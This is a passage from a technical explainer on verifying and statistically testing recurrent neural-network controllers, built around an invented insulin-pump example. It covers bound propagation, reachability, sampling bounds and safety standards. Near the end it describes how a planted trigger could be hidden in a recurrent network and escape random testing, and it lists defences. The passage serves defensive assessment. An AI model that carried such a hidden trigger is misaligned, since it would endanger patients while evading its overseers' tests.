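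The limits that Jacoby and colleagues use always grow in proportion to time, so they become too loose in long runs. Take a network with h_t = ReLU(0.5h_(t−1) + x_t) and inputs between 0 and 1. Its hidden state never reaches 2, but the tightest limit that grows in proportion to time allows 288 after 288 steps. Jacoby and colleagues report that, for this reason, they could generally prove fewer queries at longer horizons. A constant limit of 2 would be much tighter, and every step preserves it because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.

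### How over-approximation grows

A bound that includes hidden states no run can reach is an over-approximation. A proof that uses one is still sound, but the excess can grow at every step. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, each initially between −1 and 1, and every step rotates it by 45°. After ten steps, the square of possible hidden states has turned by 450° and is back in its original position.

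Interval bounds track each number separately, so at every step they replace the tilted square with the smallest upright square around it, which is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger square, including corners that no hidden state reaches. After ten steps the bounds are 32 times as wide as the true set, and after the pump's 288 steps, about 2 × 10⁴³ times.

Gated cells cause a similar problem. In a GRU, the new value (1 − z)h + zc is a weighted average of the old value h and the candidate c, so it stays between −1 and 1 if h and c are both in that range. Interval arithmetic treats 1 − z and z as unrelated, so if z can be anything from 0 to 1, the computed range is −2 to 2 after one step, −3 to 3 after two steps, and −289 to 289 after 288 steps.

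Linear bounds lose less precision than constant bounds because they enclose each quantity between two linear functions of the inputs. They represent a rotation exactly, so errors arise only where the network is nonlinear. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual bounds. The upper bound is the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and the lower bound is αz, where the verifier can pick any α between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper bound is (z + 1)/2, which is too high by 0.5 at z = 0.

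A recurrent network carries such an error forward. If each step multiplies the hidden state by 1.01, an excess of 0.5 at the first step can grow to 8.7 by the end of the day. If every step adds another 0.5, the total can reach about 830. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) therefore treats an inexact bound on an early neuron as more harmful than one on a late neuron.

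For gated cells, a verifier also needs linear bounds on products such as zc. If z is at least l_z and c is at least l_c, then (z − l_z)(c − l_c) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the linear lower bound zc ≥ l_c z + l_z c − l_z l_c, and an upper bound follows in the same way.

Liang and colleagues describe POPQORN, which uses linear approximations, as the first framework to quantify a recurrent network's robustness. The later tools Cert-RNN and Prover are more precise and handle larger cases. Cert-RNN uses zonotopes, which are linearly transformed boxes and can represent a shape such as a rotated square exactly. Prover, by Ryou and colleagues, combines linear programming with polyhedra. All three focus mainly on robustness rather than on temporal rules like the pump's.

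### Following the exact set

A verifier can avoid over-approximation by computing the reachable set exactly. For a ReLU network, this set is a union of polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. When a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, the ReLU cuts a polytope into two pieces and flattens one of them, so the number of pieces can double with each such neuron.

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, compared several ways to manage this growth. Their network has seven hidden neurons and runs for 110 steps. It imitates an experiment in which a person watches moving dots and decides whether they drift left or right. The main property was that the network always chooses correctly when all the evidence points the same way. They checked it for 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes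 for each:

| Method | Ranges settled |
|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 19 |
| Polytopes | 23 |
| Polytopes, merged when there are too many | 25 |
| Star sets, replaced by boxes when there are too many | 25 |
| Polytopes with a search for invariants | 27 |

A star set consists of a centre, several directions, and inequalities that limit how far a point may lie along each direction. A linear step changes only the centre and the directions, so the verifier need not recompute the faces of the region. Tran and colleagues (2023) later based a method for recurrent networks on star sets.

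The search for invariants enlarges a polytope until the network maps it into itself. If the enlarged polytope is still safe, the verifier can stop there. This method settled all eight of the difficult ranges with evidence in one direction, while exact star sets settled none in time. On the three difficult ranges in the other direction, star sets took half a second and all the polytope methods failed, because the number of faces reached about 100,000 within 15 steps. The running time is therefore hard to predict even for a single network with seven neurons.

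### Why "unknown" is not "unsafe"

In the rotation example, neither number can exceed √2. Interval bounds reach 2 after two steps, so they cannot prove even that both numbers stay below 2. A sound verifier that uses them has to return "unknown", although the property is true. Jacoby and colleagues likewise do not know whether their networks are vulnerable in the 931 queries they could not prove, or whether a better invariant would have worked. Counting such cases as failures makes the network look worse than the evidence shows, and leaving them out makes it look better.

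Branch and bound can settle an unknown case by dividing it. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier splits the input set, or treats positive and negative inputs to a neuron as separate cases, and computes new bounds for each part. Fixing the sign of a neuron's input makes its ReLU linear, so the ReLU no longer adds any error. The verifier proves the property once every part passes, and refutes it once any part yields a counterexample.

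This makes the method complete, but in the worst case each undecided neuron doubles the work. If 1% of the pump's 4,608 unrolled hidden units were undecided ReLUs, there could be 2⁴⁶, or about 7 × 10¹³, combinations of signs. A verifier can often rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in general. Engineers can save time by searching for a violation first, since a single violation makes the proof unnecessary.

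### State-space models

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) describes the formal verification of state space models as largely unexplored. These models often have simpler state updates than an LSTM or GRU, which makes some proofs about very long sequences possible.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses interval bounds on models that multiply their state by a fixed matrix A at each step. If the absolute values in every row of A add up to less than 1, each step shrinks the old interval before the new input widens it. With a largest row sum of 0.9 and inputs that add 0.1 to the width at each step, the width settles at no more than 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The 45° rotation doesn't meet this condition, because the absolute values in each of its rows add up to √2. The condition also makes the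 effect of old inputs on the state fade over time.

The paper applies the idea to a small recurrent component that detects harmful prompts to a language model, but its formal results cover only a simplified linear model. A plain linear classifier on the language model's internal vectors already separated harmful from harmless prompts, and the recurrent component did no better.

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, treat Mamba, a model whose update depends on the input. They break its state into separate numbers, each of which changes by

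h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + (1 − a_t) c_t

This is again a weighted average. Both a_t, which lies between 0 and 1, and the target value c_t depend on the layer's input but not on h. The model computes a timescale from the input and uses it to set a_t. When the timescale is short, h hardly changes during the step.

Humphries and Midgley compare two runs that start from the same state. Suppose all target values lie between −M and M, those of the two runs differ by at most η, and the timescales differ by at most a factor r. Then a_t differs by at most (r − 1)(1 − a_t), so the gap between the two states satisfies

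gap_t ≤ a_t × gap_(t−1) + (1 − a_t) × E, where E = η + 2M(r − 1)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the previous gap and E, so a gap that starts at 0 never exceeds E, however long the run is. With M = 1, η = 0 and timescales that differ by up to 10%, the limit is 0.2. Some runs have gaps arbitrarily close to 0.095, so no limit based on the same information could be much more than twice as tight.

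The bound for a whole trained model is far looser. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on a day of stock-exchange order data and derived bounds for each block, a unit that contains many such cells and several other layers. These bounds were more than 100,000 times larger than any change that gradient-based attacks could produce. The attacks give only a lower limit on the maximum change, so the true maximum could lie anywhere between that limit and the bound. The bounds hold for every input to the block, but bounds this loose would rarely be enough to show that a controller stays within a safe limit.

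### Why more samples do not add up to a proof

Sampling more densely is not a practical way to reach a proof when the input has many dimensions. Suppose the input space is a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Covering it with boxes whose sides are 0.1 long takes ten boxes along each side, or 10²⁰ in total. At a million runs per second, testing the centre of every box would take about three million years.

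Testing the centres also leaves the space between them unchecked. To cover it, the engineers need a Lipschitz constant L, a proven limit on how much the output can change per unit change in the input. If every input in a box differs from the centre by at most 0.05 in each component, the output differs by at most 0.05L. If the output at the centre is 0.2 below the safety limit, the whole box is therefore safe when L is at most 4. If L is 40, the boxes have to be a tenth as wide, and the 20-dimensional cube needs 10⁴⁰ of them.

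The constant must come from analyzing the weights, because an estimate from samples, as in GoTube, holds only at a given confidence level. A simple analysis multiplies the limits for the individual steps, so if each step can amplify a change in the hidden state by 10%, the limit grows by a factor of about 8 × 10¹¹ over 288 steps. The true constant may be much smaller, for the same reasons that make interval bounds too wide.

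Sampling avoids all of this by making a weaker claim, which is how RNN-ProVe could be thousands of times faster than a bound-based baseline.

### Proving what is provable and sampling the rest

BPMC2, Liang and colleagues' tool, represents the permitted input sequences as polyhedra and propagates them through the network. In the worst case, the number of corners roughly squares at every layer and time step, so BPMC2 replaces complicated polyhedra with simpler ones that enclose them. On the network with the longest input sequences, this cut the running time from about 14 seconds to just over one.

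BPMC2 proves the property if all the enclosed outputs satisfy it. Otherwise, it works backwards from the outputs that violate the property to check whether any permitted input produces them. To estimate how often the property holds, it draws random points from a box around the outputs, discards those that no permitted input can produce, and counts how many of the rest satisfy the property. Its percentages are therefore shares of the output volume rather than of the runs.

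The experiments used five networks with random weights, at most four hidden layers and sequences of three to six inputs. On the smallest network used for robustness tests, BPMC2 proved that adding 0.05 to one component of the last input never changes the classification. When 0.1 was added instead, it found violations, and 70.5% of the outputs kept the original class. It also tested temporal properties. For one network, a steadily rising input led to the second class in only 17.4% of the output volume. The networks were untrained, so the results show that the method runs, but not how well it would handle a real controller.

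To save time, BPMC2's backward search follows only a limited number of sampled points and stops when none are left, so it could miss an input that produces a forbidden output. A "satisfied" verdict is a proof if the enclosed outputs were all safe to begin with, but it may not be one if it depends on this search.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, obtain a range that certainly contains the probability of a safe output. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, whose probability in any box is easy to calculate. The method works as follows:

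1. Take the unresolved box with the highest probability, starting with one that covers almost all inputs.
2. Run the network on random inputs from this box and use the results to guess where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies.
3. Split the box along this guess and compute linear bounds for each part.
4. Mark a part as safe or unsafe if the bounds prove it, and otherwise keep it as unresolved.

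The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. A bad guess from the samples in step 2 slows the search but cannot make the range wrong, because the method marks each box using only the linear bounds.

Li and colleagues applied the method only to feedforward networks. For nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they were 8 to 65 points wide. The 65-point range excludes very little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still performs poorly in high dimensions in the worst case.

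Plain sampling gives a narrower range in most of these cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, 46,050 random inputs give a range 1.5 percentage points wide at 99% confidence for any network, and only the narrowest of Li and colleagues' ranges matches that. Their ranges don't have the 1% chance of being wrong that sampling has, but even the narrowest is about 150 times too wide to show that p is at most 10⁻⁴.

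The pump's engineers could make such a method more practical by reducing the number of random quantities. If a day depended only on the patient's insulin sensitivity, the size of one meal and a constant sensor error, they would have to split a three-dimensional space instead of a 288-dimensional one. They would still have to propagate the linear bounds through 288 steps of the network and the patient model, and the result would cover only days that these three quantities fully describe.

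### What a proof takes for granted

A proof applies to the property as the engineers wrote it. With the faulty checker described earlier, a verifier could prove that the checker never reports a violation, even though the pump still raises doses it should not.

The environment can also differ from the one in the proof. Akintunde and colleagues replaced the pendulum's equations with a ReLU network that approximates them, so a proof that the pendulum stays within 18° applies to the approximation. It extends to the real pendulum only if the remaining margin is larger than the approximation's accumulated error.

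For the pump, the engineers could leave out the patient model and allow any readings that change by at most a stated amount per step. The proof would then cover every patient whose readings obey this limit. But it would be harder to obtain, because a single forbidden rise after an unrealistic sequence of readings would refute the property.

Another gap is that proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while software rounds them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. The pump's rule is especially sensitive to rounding because it compares two doses. A proof that the new dose is never higher than the old one allows them to be equal, and rounding could then make the new dose slightly higher. The engineers could prove a stricter property that leaves room for rounding, such as a decrease of at least 0.001 units, but the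 controller might not satisfy it.

The verifier's own calculations can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to numerical errors in the underlying software, although they believe these errors are insignificant. They also tried a model checker that uses exact arithmetic, but it took more than 20 hours on variants of their main property. Humphries and Midgley used a proof assistant to check some of their supporting results, but not the main theorem. They tested the code that computes the bounds for a trained model but did not formally verify it.

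Sampling has an advantage here because engineers can test the same software that will run on the pump, on the same hardware. The test then includes any rounding errors, but only those that occur on the sampled days.

The table compares the methods, with the horizons that the experiments reached:

| Method | Claim | Main assumptions | Horizon | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with a zero-failure bound | p is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | Independent runs from the stated distribution | Any length that engineers can simulate | 46,050 runs for ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 1%, whatever the size of the network |
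| Sound but incomplete verification | No permitted run violates the property, or "unknown" | Correct property, environment model and arithmetic | 180 steps on a small network (Jacoby and colleagues) | Seconds to hours, possibly without an answer |
| Complete verification | No permitted run violates the property, or a counterexample | The same | Seven steps with 16 hidden units (Akintunde and colleagues), 110 with seven (Zhang and colleagues) | Exponential in the worst case, with frequent timeouts |
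| BPMC2 | A proof, or an estimated share of the output volume | ReLU network, and a backward search that misses nothing | Three to six steps (Liang and colleagues) | Seconds on tiny networks, with very fast growth in the worst case |
| Guaranteed probability range | p certainly lies between two limits | Normally distributed inputs and correct arithmetic | Feedforward networks only (Li and colleagues) | Minutes with five inputs, growing steeply with more |

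## Using sampling results as safety evidence

If the pump's controller completes its 46,050 simulated days without a violation, the engineers can claim with 99% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴ per day. An assessor deciding whether patients may use the pump needs to know how many violations that bound would still allow, and how well the simulated days represent real ones.

### From one pump to a fleet

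At a p of 10⁻⁴, a fleet of 10,000 pumps would have 365 expected violating days a year. The true number may be much lower, but the assessor can't assume that from the test. To limit the whole fleet to one expected violating day a year, the engineers would need to show that p is at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which takes 16.8 million clean days.

Only some violations cause injury. If one violating day in 1,000 led to an injury from a dangerous drop in glucose, 365 violating days a year would cause about 0.4 injuries. The engineers need separate evidence for the one-in-1,000 rate, preferably clinical data. If they estimate the rate with the same simulator, a mistake in the patient model could make both violations and injuries look too rare.

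### The limits of testing

Safety standards often state their targets as failures per hour. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Annex D of the standard describes how to support a claim to one of these levels with a record of failure-free operation. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the hours required, which follow from the zero-failure bound. The table adds how long it would take to accumulate those hours with 100 real pumps, or with one computer that needs a millisecond per step. The last row gives a target for some critical aircraft equipment.

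| Failures per hour below | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | 100 real pumps | One computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 6 months | 1.5 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 5 years | 15 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 53 years | 6 days |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 530 years | 64 days |
| 10⁻⁹ (aircraft) | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 5,300 years | 21 months |

A limit of 10⁻⁴ per day is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the range for SIL 1.

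Road tests of self-driving cars face the same problem, and they can't be sped up. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. In December 2025, Strigini still considered Kalra and Paddock's conclusion right if failure-free driving is the only evidence (quoted in Jones, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). He also named its main assumption, that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

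NASA researchers reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, express the expected time until a test reveals the first failure as

test time = R × K × t / P

Here R is the time it takes to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour, t is the mission length in hours, and P is the allowed probability of failure per mission. For a flight controller that reads ten inputs per second and runs in real time, a P of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission requires more than a million years of testing.

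Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. According to the trend, reaching the aircraft target would require removing 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. A team that keeps retraining a network faces the same difficulty, and it also doesn't know whether each retraining removes a fault without adding another.

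Butler and Finelli allow for exceptions such as the pump, a slow system that engineers can test quickly. It receives only 12 inputs per hour, and testing each one takes a millisecond instead of five minutes. The formula then gives a test time of 139 days for a P of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the zero-failure bound at 99% confidence requires 4.6 times as long.

But the test equipment might be faulty. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that fast simulation makes very long tests feasible, which makes doubts about the test software and the program that judges the outputs more important. Suppose the engineers initially think the pump is equally likely to be good or bad, and there is a 1% chance that their test software misses every violation. A bad pump then has at least a 1% chance of passing, however long the test. After a clean test, the probability that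 the pump is bad is at least 0.005/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1%. The engineers can lower this minimum by checking the test software, but not by simulating more days.

No single number marks the limit of testing. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Strigini reply that they never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the computer-based protection system was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 10⁻³. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for the station's protection system as 10⁻⁷, so most of the safety argument had to rely on other evidence.

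### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have a proof with a few doubtful assumptions, or a safety mechanism that works independently of the network. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior for p, which few engineers could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that they can justify and assumes the worst case for the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this method to self-driving cars, partly in response to Kalra and Paddock.

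Suppose the engineers can justify a probability θ that the pump never breaks its rule, so that p is 0, and know nothing else. For the claim "p is at most ε", the worst case is that all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies just above ε. A pump with such a p makes the claim false, and it is more likely to pass the test than any worse pump. After n clean days, the probability that the claim is true is therefore at least

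θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ)

| Prior probability θ that p is 0 | Clean days needed for 99% and ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67,900 |
| 50% | 45,900 |
| 90% | 24,000 |
| 99% | 0 |

A well-supported prior can therefore halve the length of the test. If θ is 0, the formula gives 0 however long the test is, so the method cannot replace prior evidence.

The engineers have to justify θ without using the test results. Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and good development practice are evidence that software may be free of faults, rather than that it has a particular failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) discusses safety subsystems as a basis for prior confidence. In the pump, such a subsystem could be a few lines of code that keep the dose from rising after three low readings, whatever the network calculates. The engineers could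 test this code on every relevant sequence, as they did with the checker. A θ of 90% for the combined system would then be much easier to defend than one based on the network's training.

The worst case also depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one claim can be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that software will complete its next m tasks without failure. With a θ of 90% and 46,050 clean days, their formula gives a probability of at least 97.4% that the next 46,050 days will also be clean. Here the worst p for the remaining 10% is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. A larger p would probably have caused a violation during the test, and a smaller p would be less likely to cause a violation later.

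A fleet of 10,000 pumps accumulates 46,050 days of use in less than five days. Over a full year, the fleet accumulates 3.65 million days of use, for which the guaranteed probability of no violation is only 90.6%. This is barely above the 90% the engineers started with, because the test was so short compared with the use it is supposed to cover.

These calculations still assume independent runs. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can greatly affect the results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies conservative claims that do not rely on this assumption.

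### What an assessor has to check

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs must have identical distributions in testing and in use. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Nobody used this mode in normal operation, so the combination never appears in the test records. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the software fails there despite having no failures in the test records. The pump's engineers don't need strictly identical distributions, because they can add the largest difference between the two distributions to their limit. But the example shows that a single unusual combination of inputs can account for all of that difference.

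The assessor can compare the simulated days with real ones. If 2% of simulated days contain three low readings in a row, about 10 of 500 real days should too. If 25 do, the condition has failed.

**Independent runs.** For software with memory, Ladkin and Littlewood count the whole sequence of inputs from one reset to the next as a single run. Even a restart does not always erase every trace of the previous run: they mention that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to generate random numbers. The assessor can rerun the simulated days in a different order, each with its original seed (the number that determines its random draws). If any dose changes, something carries over from one day to the next.

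The real pump must then reset its hidden state as often as the simulation does. If it resets only when the patient changes the battery, every 30 days, the test covers only the first day after each change. The engineers could simulate 46,050 periods of 30 days instead, which would take about 4.6 days of computing and bound the chance of a violation in a whole period at 10⁻⁴.

If the checker misses a share m of violating days at random, the upper limit that a clean test places on the probability p of a violating day rises from ε to ε/(1 − m), so missing half of them doubles the limit. The assessor can test the checker by inserting days with known violations and seeing whether it reports them all. If it reports all of 459 randomly chosen violating days, m is at most 1% with 99% confidence, at least for violations of the kind inserted.

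The pump must keep the exact weights, software and arithmetic used in the test. Engineers often round a network's numbers to save memory on a small device, and in a recurrent network this can stop the hidden state from updating. Suppose the pump stores each component of a GRU's hidden state in steps of 1/128, and a gate value of 0.001 lets the component move toward its new value by at most 0.002 per reading. The pump rounds each change to 0, so the component never moves. In the test, with finer arithmetic, it would move a quarter of the way to the new value in a day. The assessor can replay some of the simulated days on a real pump and compare the doses with those in the test.

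To validate the simulator, the engineers should compare it with patient data they did not use to build it. Very rare errors are hard to find this way. If a certain kind of day occurs once in 10,000 real days and the simulator never produces it, the engineers need 46,050 real days for a 99% chance of seeing one. Validating the simulator this closely by comparison alone would take as many real days as testing the pump directly, so the engineers have to rely partly on medical knowledge of how patients respond to insulin, food and exercise.

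Assessors also have to look for influences missing from the simulator. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who were sure that their software did not depend on GPS signals. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Before sampling begins, the engineers can deposit the plan and a digital fingerprint of the network's weights with the assessor, who then chooses the random seed. This prevents the engineers from trying several seeds and reporting the best result. If the number of runs or the fingerprint differs from the deposited record, the stated confidence no longer applies.

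Complete logs, including the seeds, let the assessor repeat any simulated day and compare every dose. Every day started must also have a verdict. Suppose the simulation crashes on 50 of 46,100 days and the engineers drop those days. They may be exactly the days when glucose fell sharply. Counting all 50 as violations raises the upper limit on the violation probability from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.5 × 10⁻³.

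### Monitoring after release

A clean test is evidence about the pump and its patients at the time of the test. If doctors later prescribe the pump to children, or the manufacturer changes the sensor, the violation probability p can change even though the network stays the same. If violations occur only on the 2% of days with three low readings in a row, a p of 10⁻⁴ means that 0.5% of those days contain a violation. If such days become five times as common and that 0.5% rate stays the same, p rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

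The engineers can notice this before violations become common, because about 200 of the 10,000 pumps should report such a day on any given date, with a typical variation of 14. A rise to 300 would be a clear warning. Counting only violations would reveal a change more slowly, since a fleet that just meets the limit has one per day on average. An alarm set at six or more violations in a day would go off by chance about once every 4.6 years. It would have a 93% probability of detecting a tenfold increase on the first day, but would take about two months on average to detect a doubling. A second alarm, set at 43 violations in 30 days, would usually detect a doubling within a month. These figures assume that pumps fail independently, so a faulty batch of sensors could set off either alarm even if the average risk had hardly changed.

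If the pumps record every reading and dose, the checker can judge each real day exactly. For incomplete records, Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, presented a statistical method at the FORTE conference in 2025. It checks whether a system may have broken its rule between the recorded steps:

1. Simulate the system from a random starting point with random disturbances.
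2. Keep the simulated run only if it agrees with every record in the log, within the sensor's margin of error.
3. Stop and report a violation if a run that agrees with the log is unsafe. Otherwise continue until K such runs are safe.

By default, K is about 1,146, and passing the test supports the claim that at least 99% of the runs that fit the log are safe. Ghosh and André call the 99% the confidence, but it corresponds to 1 − ε. If the true share of safe runs were just below 99%, the chance of passing would be about one in 100,000.

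Each analysis took less than 250 seconds on models of a jet engine, an electrical oscillator and a car with a neural-network controller. The method slows down as the log becomes more complete, because fewer simulated runs agree with the log. For the jet engine, 31% of runs agreed when the log contained 3% of the time steps, but only 2.7% did when it contained 11%.

An unsafe run that fits the log shows that a violation could have happened, although Ghosh and André treat it as proof that the system is unsafe. The percentage also depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances. The method examines one past period of operation, so it detects drift in the patient population only if the engineers compare many periods.

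### Attackers and planted triggers

A limit on p does not protect against someone who chooses the inputs. Even if only one possible day in a trillion leads to a violation, an attacker who can find that day and control the sensor readings can cause the violation whenever they like. The risk then depends on the chance that an attacker gains access and succeeds, which sampling random days does not measure.

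Someone with access to the training process could also plant a trigger, a rare pattern of inputs that makes the network misbehave. Suppose the trigger is six particular readings in a row. If readings were uniformly random, the probability that a given day contains the trigger would be about 10⁻¹³, and the probability that it appears anywhere in 46,050 days would be about six in a billion. Real readings are not uniform, but the attacker can choose a pattern that patients almost never produce. In a recurrent network, the hidden state could carry the trigger's effect for hours, so the readings around the violation might look ordinary.

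Rare-event methods such as splitting don't help if there is no sign of the violation until the trigger is complete. A proof over all permitted sequences would cover every trigger among them, but the engineers may not be able to complete one for day-long sequences. The manufacturer can restrict access to the training data and weights, authenticate the sensor's messages, and use separate code to block dangerous doses. Code that blocks every dose increase after three low readings works the same way whether the network is faulty or someone has tampered with it.

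### What standards accept

IEC 61508 allows statistical evidence but gives limited help in using it. BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7* (2000) lists Annex D as informative, meaning that the annex offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its stated scope is existing software with a history of use, such as operating systems and compilers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that another part of the standard recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating SIL 4 software. It also reports that the part containing Annex D acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

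Ladkin and Littlewood criticise developers who put their operating hours into the formulas without checking that the conditions hold. They conclude that statistical evidence and knowledge of a program's design are each rarely enough alone. The standard also recommends development practices for each SIL, but Littlewood and Strigini found no agreement on what reliability an assessor may infer from these practices.

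Newer guidance on machine learning tends to call for a reasoned argument instead of a fixed number of tests. AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine-learned components, allows both testing and formal verification. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case and sets no performance threshold. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full ISO standard. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published concept papers on machine learning that focus on how developers manage data and training. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The pump's engineers would have to justify their own ε and δ under any of these.

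### Should high-stakes systems need a guarantee?

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (Dalrymple et al.) argues that high-stakes AI systems should come with a proof or a quantified bound. The approach requires a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows how well the system meets the specification in that model. In the pump's test, the simulator is the model, the rule about low readings is the specification, and the zero-failure bound serves as the verifier.

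Critics object that the model and the specification are the parts most likely to be wrong, and that a strong guarantee about a poor model can create false confidence. For the pump, even a perfect proof that the dose never rises after three low readings would not help a patient whose dose is already too high when the readings fall. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody systematically records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

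Engineers also disagree about whether to use probabilities at all. Littlewood and Strigini report that some experienced practitioners oppose using them for design faults, because they think the numbers cannot be obtained and make it easy for people to deceive themselves. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

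The strongest reason to state a bound is to let others check it. Strigini (2025) observes that writing out a probabilistic argument can expose a claim as outlandish and lead to a more modest one that evidence can support. Given the bound "a violation on at most one simulated day in 10,000", an assessor can ask about the simulator, the number of pumps and the harm from each violation, whereas "the pump is safe" gives them nothing to test. The critics are right that the answers may matter more than reducing ε by another factor of ten.

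### An evidence record for the pump

The record below is invented, like the rest of the example. It assumes the engineers have changed the pump to reset its hidden state at midnight, as the simulation does, but have not yet added the code that blocks forbidden rises.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most one simulated day in 10,000 contains a violation, with 99% confidence |
| Property | No rise in the dose at the third or any later consecutive reading below 70 |
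| Checker | Agreed with the formula on all 5,460 short sequences, and found all 459 inserted violations |
| Network | Weights frozen before the test, with their fingerprint deposited with the assessor |
| Arithmetic | Same software as the pump, with identical doses on 500 days replayed on a real pump |
| Distribution | Simulated adults with varied meals, exercise, insulin sensitivity and sensor errors, including loose sensors |
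| Simulator check | 11 of 500 real days had three low readings in a row, compared with 10 expected |
| Plan | 46,050 independent days, no violations allowed, fixed before the assessor chose the seed |
| Earlier attempts | None under this plan |
| Result | 46,050 days started, 46,050 judged, no violations |
| Relevant days | 921 days had three low readings in a row, so at most 0.5% of such days contain a violation, with 99% confidence |
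| Logs | All seeds, readings and doses kept, and 459 days repeated by the assessor with identical results |
| Not covered | Children, low spells that continue past midnight, tampering, planted triggers, and kinds of days missing from the simulator |
| Fleet reading | Up to 365 expected violating days a year with 10,000 pumps, if real days match simulated ones |
| Monitoring | Daily count of violations and of days with three low readings in a row |
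| Expiry | Any change to the weights, software, sensor or patient group |
| Decision | No general release. A supervised trial with 100 adults for 90 days, with at most 0.9 expected violating days if the simulator is accurate |
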